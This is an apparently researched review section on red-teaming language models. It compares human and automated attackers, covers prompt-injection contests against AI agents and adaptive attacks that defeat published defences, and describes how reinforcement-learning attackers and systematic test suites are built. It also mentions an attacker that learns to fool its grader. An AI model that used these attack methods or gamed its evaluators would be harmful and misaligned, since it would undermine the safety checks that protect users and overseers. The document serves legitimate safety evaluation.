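Red-teamers' instructions also affect what they look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) began by reviewing 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Anthropic, for example, asked its workers to "make the AI behave badly" and left them to decide what was harmful, while other organisations listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Two teams testing the same system for the same harm might therefore have had very different instructions.

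The researchers then simulated red-teaming with AI models in place of human attackers. They took the instructions from five real human exercises, including Anthropic's, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. A small open model used each of the 45 resulting sets of instructions to write 100 attacks and refine them against each of five target models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

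| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm: low, medium, high | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Examples: absent, present | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Definition of harm: absent, present | 18.7%, 15.1% |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied widely by type of harm, which the averages don't show. The most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm, but for physical harm the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as instructions became more specific. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, it fell from 13.9% to about 5%, probably because the model recognised and refused requests that named a well-known danger.

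The researchers tested the effect of detail experimentally, varying it while holding the rest of the process constant. The results for examples and definitions are less secure, because these features came with the five original sets of instructions and some other difference between the sets could explain the results. The main patterns recurred when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker or as the target.

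Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model, so comparing two campaigns requires knowing their instructions. But all the factors in the analysis, including the target, explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. We also don't know whether people would respond as the language models in these simulations did. Language models are unusually sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and the researchers say their simulations cannot replace a study with human participants.

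### Cost and uneven skill

Anthropic paid its workers at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Costs for expert teams are harder to find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises by AI companies and others, none of which had published its full cost. Crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two of the developers mentioned six or seven months of testing before release.

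Open competitions attract many more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later contest with 464 participants and 13 models, which recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 chats, or 3.2%. Participants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted succeeded.

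Recruiting more people doesn't guarantee that they are skilled. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had several layers of defence. If a campaign recruits mostly people like those who didn't solve the final task, a defence may look stronger than it is.

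### Familiar topics, missing languages and expertise

Time limits push testers towards easy targets. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced teams typically concentrated on areas where they could get harmful output quickly, so more complex risks could go untested. Their evidence comes from Anthropic's campaign and a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, so it partly overlaps with the records above.

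The choice of testers leaves gaps too. Of the 115 Anthropic workers who completed a demographic survey, none was under 25, and 66% had at least a college degree, about twice the US rate. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that safety training in English carried over "surprisingly well" to the other three, but those are all major written languages. The researchers say it is not yet known whether this holds for languages with much less training text, and that testers may need to redefine harm for different political and cultural settings.

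### Disagreement over what counts as harm

Agreement among Anthropic's reviewers was low partly because "harmful" was left undefined, which is still common. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on an automated grader to judge harm.

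To see how much this matters, the researchers gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 responses to an automated attack on two of Meta's Llama models. One researcher also labelled every response and found that the attack succeeded at similar rates, on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of those to Llama-3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama-3 look much worse. The grader from the HarmBench test suite gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama-3 look better, although that gap was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The graders disagreed partly because of errors, such as the moderation tool flagging refusals that mentioned bombs, and partly over what counts as harm, such as whether to include an obviously absurd fake news story.

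Human judges can't always assess a response reliably. The researcher who labelled the responses could judge whether code would work, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Most practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* still trusted human judgement more than automated grading, but they had no common standard for choosing judges, and recruited online workers, students or colleagues.

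### Repeating a campaign on a new version

A developer who updates a model wants to know whether the same campaign would now find fewer failures. Anthropic randomly assigned workers to models, but that doesn't help compare those models with a version that appears six months later. By then some of the testers will have left and the rest will have learned new methods, so a change in the rate of successful attacks may reflect changes in the testers as much as changes in the model.

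Microsoft tested and fixed its Phi-3 models over several rounds, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no success rates for them. They also note that conventional security flaws, unlike harmful replies, are usually reproducible. Outsiders can seldom repeat a campaign. Only three of the six exercises in the 2024 review had published examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and only Anthropic had released a full set of attacks.

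Stored attacks can be useful against later models. Those from the 2025 competition also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which the competition had not included. But stored attacks can't adapt to a new model as human attackers can.

### Strain on testers

Red-teamers read disturbing material and often have to provoke it. Anthropic surveyed the people who reviewed its transcripts and received 49 responses from 15 of them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and several said they enjoyed the work. These reviewers had unusually good conditions. Anthropic paid them by the hour, kept in daily contact with them and let them skip any conversation after a preview. It also encouraged its attackers to choose only topics they could tolerate, which may help explain why the most distressing topics were rare in the data.

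In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse (2025) argues that red-teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety problem, and that some of the harm comes from having to engage with the model adversarially. Automation reduces red-teamers' exposure to harm but doesn't end it. Although AI models carried out all the attacks in the 2026 simulation, Feffer and colleagues still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a workshop for practitioners, treats the conflict between testing at scale and protecting testers as a central problem for the field.

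### "Security theater" and the case for human testers

In the best-known critique of red-teaming, a 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a visible precaution that reassures people more than it protects them. They were responding partly to a US executive order that mentioned red-teaming eight times without specifying who should do it, how, or what should follow. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, yet none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers often said little about how they fixed the problems, which made it hard to check whether the fixes had worked. The reviewers warn that without such details, red-teaming could become a stamp of approval. They acknowledge that they saw only public documents and that companies may do more in private.

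Practitioners argue that some parts of red-teaming need a person. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same model poses very different risks as a creative writing assistant and as a tool for summarising patient records, so somebody has to understand where it will be used. People are also needed to imagine how a reply would affect a grieving user, and to notice new kinds of harm before anyone can write tests for them.

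These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Feffer and colleagues concede that in every case they studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that securing AI systems will never be complete. There is good evidence that human testers find important failures, but only weak evidence that a model is safe once they have finished.

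### How much the testers missed

None of these records shows how much the testers missed. Measuring that would require a second, independent search of the same model. Anthropic's staff found one gap in the workers' data, but we can't tell from that how many others there were.

Two teams working separately could roughly estimate the total number of faults by comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing some of it. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the second team's faults, so it may have found about two thirds of all faults, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. But this assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If both teams spend their time on familiar topics, their lists will overlap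 heavily and the estimate will be too low. An automated attacker that searches differently would be a more informative second team, provided it works on the same tasks.

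## Human and automated attackers compared on the same tasks

Three studies have compared people with automated attackers on the same tasks. Automated attackers did better in the April 2025 study, people did better in the October 2025 study, and automated attackers did much better in the July 2026 study. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies counted.

| Tasks | People | Automated | What the percentages count |
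|---|---|---|---|
| 30 security puzzles (April 2025) | 47.6% | 69.5% | Cases in which a user who tried a puzzle eventually solved it |
| 29 scenarios, most with a defence in place (October 2025) | 100% | 69% | People: scenarios that at least one participant broke. Automated: scenarios broken in a single run of up to 800 queries |
| Scenarios from a 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target (July 2026) | 13% | 84% | Successful attacks across scenarios; the human figure is probably an average over individual attacks |

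### Puzzles that users solved by hand or by program

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. Users could type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them. The 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the puzzles they tried.

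Users solved 47.6% of the puzzles they attempted only by hand and 69.5% of those on which they used a program at some point. They used a program in only 347 of roughly 6,600 combinations of user and puzzle. The success rate was 63.1% in the 187 combinations where the user also worked by hand and 76.9% in the 160 that were purely automated.

Programs had the clearest advantage on puzzles that required systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on puzzles that required creative reasoning, and those who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast. The researchers started the clock at a user's first submission, so the times exclude any work on writing a program beforehand.

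The main weakness of the comparison is that users chose whether to automate. Someone who writes an attack program probably knows more about security, and wants more badly to solve the puzzle, than someone who types a few messages and leaves. So although the study shows that people who automate solve more puzzles, it doesn't show that the same person would solve more by automating. The way the researchers identified automation weakens the comparison further. They had no record of who used a program, so they began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A user who gave up after five messages therefore counted as a failure of the manual method. For less obvious sessions, they relied partly on two language models, one of which flagged 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

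### Twelve defences, a search program and a crowd

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Three of the defences trained a model on existing attacks. Against one of them, attacks from a fixed test suite succeeded only 2% of the time, but an automated search that revised its attacks based on the model's responses succeeded 96% of the time. Another automated attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded in every case the researchers tried against the other two. Those models had learned to resist the attacks in their training data, but not new ones.

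Fixed attacks were also a poor test of other defences. The researchers used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) handles office tasks while reading text that an attacker may have altered. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence.

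The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The participants and the automated search attempted 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, a model and usually a defence. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). Nasr and colleagues concluded that developers could not yet rely entirely on automated attackers.

That conclusion was reasonable, but the comparison favoured people, because it used the best result from up to several hundred participants but only a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants.

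Nasr and colleagues expected the search to benefit from repeated runs because its results varied a lot between runs. If it had the same 69% chance of success in every scenario, a second run would raise its overall success rate to about 90%. If the nine remaining scenarios were too hard for it, more runs wouldn't help. The study doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

### The 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge

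The scenarios for the July 2026 comparison came from the 464-person contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes the contest's 41 scenarios, which covered agents that used online tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In each scenario, participants controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, and used it to try to make the agent take a specified harmful action. An attack counted only if the agent's reply also met certain conditions, which usually included giving the user no sign that anything was wrong.

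Participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn to succeed, so they could not mislead the agent gradually.

The success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest target. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on it, but they broke it at least once in 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios (35%). They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and broke it in all 37 scenarios. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

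The organisers kept 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much easier target, worked on Opus 4.5. A stored suite is therefore more demanding if its attacks were collected against a model that was hard to break. But many attacks failed even when rerun on the model they had originally beaten, so a single failed rerun is weak evidence that a developer has fixed a fault.

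### GPT-Red on the contest's scenarios

OpenAI used a replica of this contest to test GPT-Red, an attacking model trained by self-play. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These scenarios differed from those GPT-Red had trained on.

*GPT-Red*, the accompanying paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), also tested GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red was built from. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the human attackers. It did considerably better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of tries. So part of GPT-Red's advantage over the human attackers came from trying attacks on the target during the test, and part came from its training.

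The 13% almost certainly understates what the human participants achieved together. The contest's organisers stored 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any scenario, so participants must have broken it in at least 13 of the original 41 scenarios, or about a third. Unless OpenAI's replica left out many of those scenarios, 13% can't be the share that participants broke. Wallace and colleagues say the comparison is between average attack success rates, which suggests that 13% is the success rate of a typical human attack.

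GPT-Red also had better information. OpenAI's set-up could show it everything the target did in response to an attack, and often the probability the target had assigned to each word of its response. The models it trained against included OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, possibly GPT-5.1 itself. The contest's participants used a web page and didn't know which model they were attacking.

Two other tests suggest that GPT-Red's ability extends beyond these scenarios, although neither included human attackers. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. In the other test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an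 expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

Wallace and colleagues caution that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The contest could not have measured that ability, since its designers had already chosen the scenarios and harmful actions. GPT-Red also had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content.

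Anthropic has since announced a similar result. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (October 2026), the company's automated system found weaknesses in safety classifiers (filters that block harmful content) within 48 hours.

AI companies have nevertheless kept recruiting human attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the Gray Swan contest between early 2026 and August. Gray Swan then offered $300,000 in prizes for attacks on models from leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

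### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is between a crowd's best attempt and its average one. If each attack independently had a 13% chance of succeeding in every scenario, a crowd that made 33 attacks on each would score about 13% by its average attempt and about 99% by its best.

However, the crowd's result also depends on how the chance varies across scenarios. If the chance were 26% in half the scenarios and zero in the rest, the average would still be 13%, but even a huge crowd would break only half the scenarios. So we can't convert OpenAI's 13% into a figure comparable with the 100% from October 2025.

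The results of the October 2025 competition would have looked very different if Nasr and colleagues had compared average submissions. For 23 of the 30 combinations of defence and model in their detailed results, fewer than one submission in ten succeeded. The contest's rules also affected these rates. The success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with one filter in place, although the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so some may have kept resubmitting versions of an attack that already worked.

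The attackers also differed in how many attempts they could make and how much feedback they received. Nasr and colleagues note that an automated attacker can make far more attempts than a person but may still need less time. Giving both sides the same number of queries would not make them equal, because some attackers learn more from each query. In a separate OpenAI experiment, an attacker that used each response to improve its next attempt did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

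All three studies gave the attackers fixed goals and a clear test of success, which suits automation. But Microsoft's red team found some of its most useful results by asking what could go wrong with a particular product. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have discovered some strategies that automated attackers had not found on their own and that worked on many models. However, people often miss effective inputs that look unnatural.

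Automated attackers also improved in the nine months between the second and third studies. The October 2025 search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to suggest attacks, without training it for the task. OpenAI started GPT-Red from a newer model and trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI had already argued, about an earlier automated attacker, that such systems become stronger as their underlying models improve.

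Together, the results suggest that the best automated attackers now outperform a typical human contestant on well-defined prompt injection tasks. They don't show whether automated attackers outperform the best attacks from a large crowd or are better at finding problems nobody has thought to test for.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Human testers may also become less effective as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues studied this by using weaker and stronger language models in place of human attackers. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using four attack methods meant to resemble human attacks. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and they counted the share of requests for which at least one try succeeded. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

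More capable attackers succeeded more often. Against a given target, success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

*g* = ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − ln[*t*/(1 − *t*)]

and the typical relationship with the attack success rate *s* was

ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] = 1.73*g* − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable, *g* is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. To forecast the results of human testing, the researchers assumed a person who would score 89.8%. The formula predicts that this person would succeed on 89% of requests against a target that scores 62%, but on only 11% against one that scores 95% and 2% against one that scores 98%.

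The forecast's direction is plausible, but its numbers are much less certain. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that four methods can't cover everything people do, and that people can apply what they learn on one task to the next. A knowledge test is also an imperfect measure of skill at attack or defence. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Training can also improve an attacker, as GPT-Red's advantage over GPT-5.5 shows.

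Results from human attackers in the 2025 challenge only weakly support the idea that more capable models are harder to break. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31 and, with 13 models, not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The organisers concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general capability.

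If the forecast is roughly right, a clean human campaign will become weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example, where a campaign broke 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result cut the odds that a model was unacceptable ninefold. If more capable models reduced those rates to 30% and 3%, a clean result would cut the odds by only 28%. The developer might conclude from the drop in successful attacks that its models had become safer, when its testers had only become less able to find the faults.

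However, human testers can use a strong model to write and refine attacks while they decide what is worth attacking, so the forecast applies best to people working without such help.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would give people and automated attackers the same targets, scenarios and information, including how the target responds. It would judge both by the same definition of success, using graders who don't know whether an attack came from a person or an automated system. Chouldechova and colleagues call for similar conditions whenever attack success rates are compared.

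The two sides should also have equal numbers of independent attackers. Researchers could compare fifty people with fifty separate runs of the automated system and report, for each side, the average result and the share of scenarios that at least one attacker broke. No single budget is fair to both sides, so they should report results by number of queries, hours and cost. To avoid the problem with the Crucible data, they should randomly assign people to work by hand, with automated tools or with a combination.

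Comparisons should also account for attackers' instructions and roles. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports that most instructions for people asked them to write attacks, and some also asked them to judge the model's responses. Automated systems mostly use separate models for these two jobs. A person doing both may write fewer attacks in the same time.

Such an experiment would still only compare the attackers on problems already defined. A second part could give each side the same product and a month to find whatever faults it could, and independent reviewers could count the distinct ones. The overlap between the two lists would give a rough idea of how many faults both sides had missed.

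## How systematic test suites are built and checked

Red-teamers, whether people or programs, look for failures in a model. Software engineers often start from what a program should do and write tests for each part of that behavior. Researchers have adapted this approach to language models.

### CheckList and its three kinds of test

In 2020, researchers mostly judged language software by its accuracy on held-out examples. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argued that this can overstate how well a model will work, because held-out examples often have the same biases as the training data. A single score also gives little clue to where the model fails. In their method, CheckList, the tester fills in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as understanding negation or coping with typing errors, and the columns are three kinds of test:

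- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases about one behaviour, each with a known right answer. Software that rates the mood of a text should not rate "The food is not poor" as negative.
- An invariance test makes a harmless change and checks that the result stays the same. Replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline should not alter the rating.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the result a particular way. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive.

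Invariance and directional tests compare two results from the same model, so testers can run them on real messages that nobody has labelled.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Google's service changed its rating in 20.8% of the location tests, and its rating rose in 34.6% of cases after the testers added a negative phrase. All three services failed at least 90% of the tests with negation at the end of the sentence. BERT, a research model, failed 84.8% of them, although it was 91.5% accurate on the ordinary held-out sentences containing negation.

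The researchers also tested whether the grid helps people find faults. They divided 18 practitioners into three equal groups and gave them two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The group without help wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 significant bugs. The group given the list of abilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs. The third group had both the list and tools for generating cases from templates, and found 6.2 bugs. The templates raised the number of cases per test from about 5 to 198. But they added less than one bug on average, which could be chance with six people in each group, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the list.

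CheckList also helped the experienced team behind Microsoft's service, which already had its own specialised tests and years of customer reports. In a five-hour session, the team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

The models in these experiments are obsolete, but later researchers have kept the method. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), for example, adapts CheckList's input changes to test large language models. Invariance is harder to check in a chatbot's replies than in a mood rating, which either changes or doesn't. Two good replies rarely match word for word, so a grader has to decide whether they amount to the same result.

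### From one rule to 400 cases

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that can look up orders, and one of its written rules is "do not reveal one customer's data to another". The shop's tester invents some customers, gives each a record, and fills in a grid:

| Ability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling customers apart | Ben is logged in and asks for Ana's address; the reply must not contain it | Giving Ana and Ben other names makes no difference | Ana's record now says that Ben may see her address; the assistant gives it to him |
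| Working in other languages | Ben asks in Portuguese; the reply must not contain the address | Translating the request makes no difference | None |
| Keeping track of who is asking | Ben asks after ten messages about his own order; the reply must not contain Ana's address | Adding more small talk before the request makes no difference | Ben logs out and Ana logs in; the assistant gives her the address |

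A template then turns one cell of the grid into many cases. The question "What is [customer]'s [detail]?" with five kinds of detail, eight pairs of customers and five languages gives 5 × 8 × 5 = 200 cases in which the assistant should withhold the detail. Each case also has a harmless version in which customers ask for the same detail about themselves. That makes 400 cases, but because they are so similar, they provide less information than 400 independent ones.

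The twins catch over-refusal because an assistant that refuses every request passes all 200 original cases but fails every twin. An assistant that reveals everything to everyone would get the same combined score of 50%, so the tester should report the two halves separately.

Because the tester invented the records, a program can grade the replies by searching for the detail, though it may miss a phone number written with different spacing. The rule is also unclear in places. If Ben guesses Ana's street and the assistant says he's right, it has confirmed part of her address without stating it, and even "I can't discuss Ana's account" confirms that Ana is a customer. Someone at the shop has to decide whether the rule forbids these replies before any grader can apply it.

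### Tests written by a language model

Templates produce only variations on what their author thought of. A language model can range more widely, and Perez and colleagues compared four ways of having one write questions to draw offensive replies from a chatbot, with a classifier as the grader:

1. In zero-shot generation, the model continued a list headed by a one-line description, with no examples. It wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply.
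2. In few-shot generation, the researchers put five of those questions in the prompt as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. The new questions succeeded more often and were about as varied.
3. In supervised learning, they trained the model further on the questions that had worked. This succeeded about as often as few-shot generation, but with less variety.
4. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model when its question drew a reply that the classifier considered offensive. The success rate rose above 40% in the most aggressive version, but 78% of the questions contained the same word.

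The researchers also compared the model-written questions with 2,598 questions written by paid human attackers. One version of the reinforcement-learning method, which kept the model closer to its starting point, produced questions about as varied and as effective as the human ones. The model-written questions were better suited to finding offensive replies to innocent questions, because at most 19% of them were offensive themselves, compared with 36% of the human ones.

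### Why rewarding success makes tests alike

The model repeats the word because of how it is rewarded. If one question succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, asking them equally often succeeds 55% of the time, so a model rewarded only for success does best by always asking the first. Perez and colleagues limited this repetition by penalising the model for moving too far from its original way of writing, but *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) found that a stronger penalty makes the questions much less effective. The penalty keeps the model close to its original version, which is a poor attacker.

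The 2024 paper instead adds a reward for novelty, which shrinks as the model repeats itself. In simplified form, a test earns

reward = success + λ₁*B*₁ + λ₂*B*₂ + …

where each *B* measures in a different way how new the test is, and each λ sets how much that kind of novelty counts. Once a question has become familiar, the model can earn more by trying a different one.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, separates choosing what to test from writing the tests. The researchers first had a language model list thousands of specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no criterion for success. They then trained an attacking model to achieve whichever goal it was given. In a further version, the attacker made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for attempts unlike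 its earlier ones. The rewards for success and novelty were multiplied together, so a new but ineffective attack received almost no reward.

They compared these methods by using each to try to get forbidden content from GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, variety measures how much the attack texts differ, and success is the share of attacks that drew a reply OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

| Method | Variety | Success |
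|---|---|---|
| No training, one example in the prompt | 0.24 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 96% |
| Reward for success and novelty | 0.08 | 69% |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 89% |
| Separate goals, and a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 86% |

Separate goals gave a much better balance, but most attacks had little to do with their assigned goals. When the researchers counted only replies that met the assigned goal's criterion, success fell to 15% for the simpler version and 3% for the version with repeated attempts. The reward combined that criterion with the moderation tool's verdict, and the attackers had learned to elicit any content the tool would flag. The method worked better for prompt injections, where the criterion was the only measure of success. The version with repeated attempts succeeded 42% of the time on these, with almost as much variety as the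 untrained model.

Variety is also hard to measure. The attacks from the novelty reward scored better for variety but still looked fairly uniform to the researchers. Beutel and colleagues also warn that an attacker may learn to fool the grader instead of the target, in which case the suite would contain failures that never happened.

NVIDIA has since trained an attacker that accepts new goals in plain language. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a large model to turn each goal into specific examples, possible approaches and a rubric for judging success. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then learns to write the tests. It receives a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

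On the goals used in training, the attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% after training. On new goals it rose from 21% to 29%, and to 38% for another version of the trained model. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because a language model graded the familiar goals and fixed programs graded the new ones. But the different grading makes the improvement on new goals more convincing, since the attacker had no chance to learn the programs' weaknesses.

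Variety remained a problem, since the untrained model's successful tests were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success, but it made training unstable and ruined some runs. On some new goals every test failed, because the large model had drifted from the original goal while elaborating it, and the grader was checking for something else. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that people need to check goal descriptions carefully.

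All these attackers trained against a fixed target. The next section, on using tests in training, covers self-play, in which the target also learns.

### Testing what developers claim

A suite can contain thousands of varied cases and still miss behaviour a developer has promised. To check for this, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, started from the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A system card is a developer's description of a model's behaviour, risks and test results.

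Software extracted 178 statements about mental health and self-harm, violent and harmful content, and fairness. Three researchers judged that 56 of them were claims about the model, of which 29 (52%) could be tested by prompting it. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders could not repeat, six concerned one component in isolation, and three were claims that no prompt could objectively confirm or contradict. Anthropic's card had a larger share of testable claims (20 of 31) than OpenAI's (9 of 25).

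The researchers then looked for relevant tests in SORRY-Bench, a widely used suite of 440 requests that a model should refuse. They selected 97 requests on the three topics and decided which ones would provide evidence about each claim. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had at least one such request. A suite can therefore have a section on self-harm without testing a developer's claims about it.

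Refusal was the right thing to check for 11 of the 29 claims, and the suite covered nine of those 11. A claim that a model occasionally complies with harmful requests, for example, is testable, but checking for refusal is the wrong test because another case of compliance would support the claim.

Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original requests. A program then made small changes to the requests, such as replacing words with synonyms, rephrasing sentences or swapping one social group for another. This is a form of invariance testing, since a model that refuses a harmful request should also refuse a close variant. The researchers sent each model 1,836 variants and had three automated graders vote on every reply. The graders flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but apparently complied with the variant.

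Reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 flagged cases (6%) as real failures. In 159 cases, the change had removed the harmful intent, so the model was right to answer. In another 18, the reviewers couldn't agree on the intent. In the remaining 135, the request was still harmful or might have been, but the model had not really complied in 94 of these, and the reviewers were unsure or disagreed in 22. Even if all 40 undecided cases were real failures, the total would be 59, or 19% of those flagged.

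The 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine covered claims. This result is less solid than it looks because one reply can count against several claims. The study's breakdown by topic implies that a single confirmed reply from Claude Opus 4.8 accounts for four of the six. Another contradicted claim, that the model's behaviour "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", came from Anthropic's report on a specific test of bias. The researchers counted a list of ethnic slurs as a counterexample, which is reasonable only if the claim was a promise about the model in general rather than just that test. They agreed only moderately on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict.

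### What an automated count measures

It would be a mistake to divide every published count of failures by 16. The share of alarms that were real varied greatly by topic even within this study, as its detailed results show:

| Topic | Flagged by the graders | Confirmed by people | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and harmful content | 43 | 13 | 30% |
| Fairness and bias | 209 | 5 | 2% |
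| Mental health and self-harm | 60 | 1 | 2% |

The share also depends on how often the model really fails. If *p* is the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the testing process flags, and *f* the share of other cases that it flags by mistake, the count as a share of all cases will be

flagged share = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

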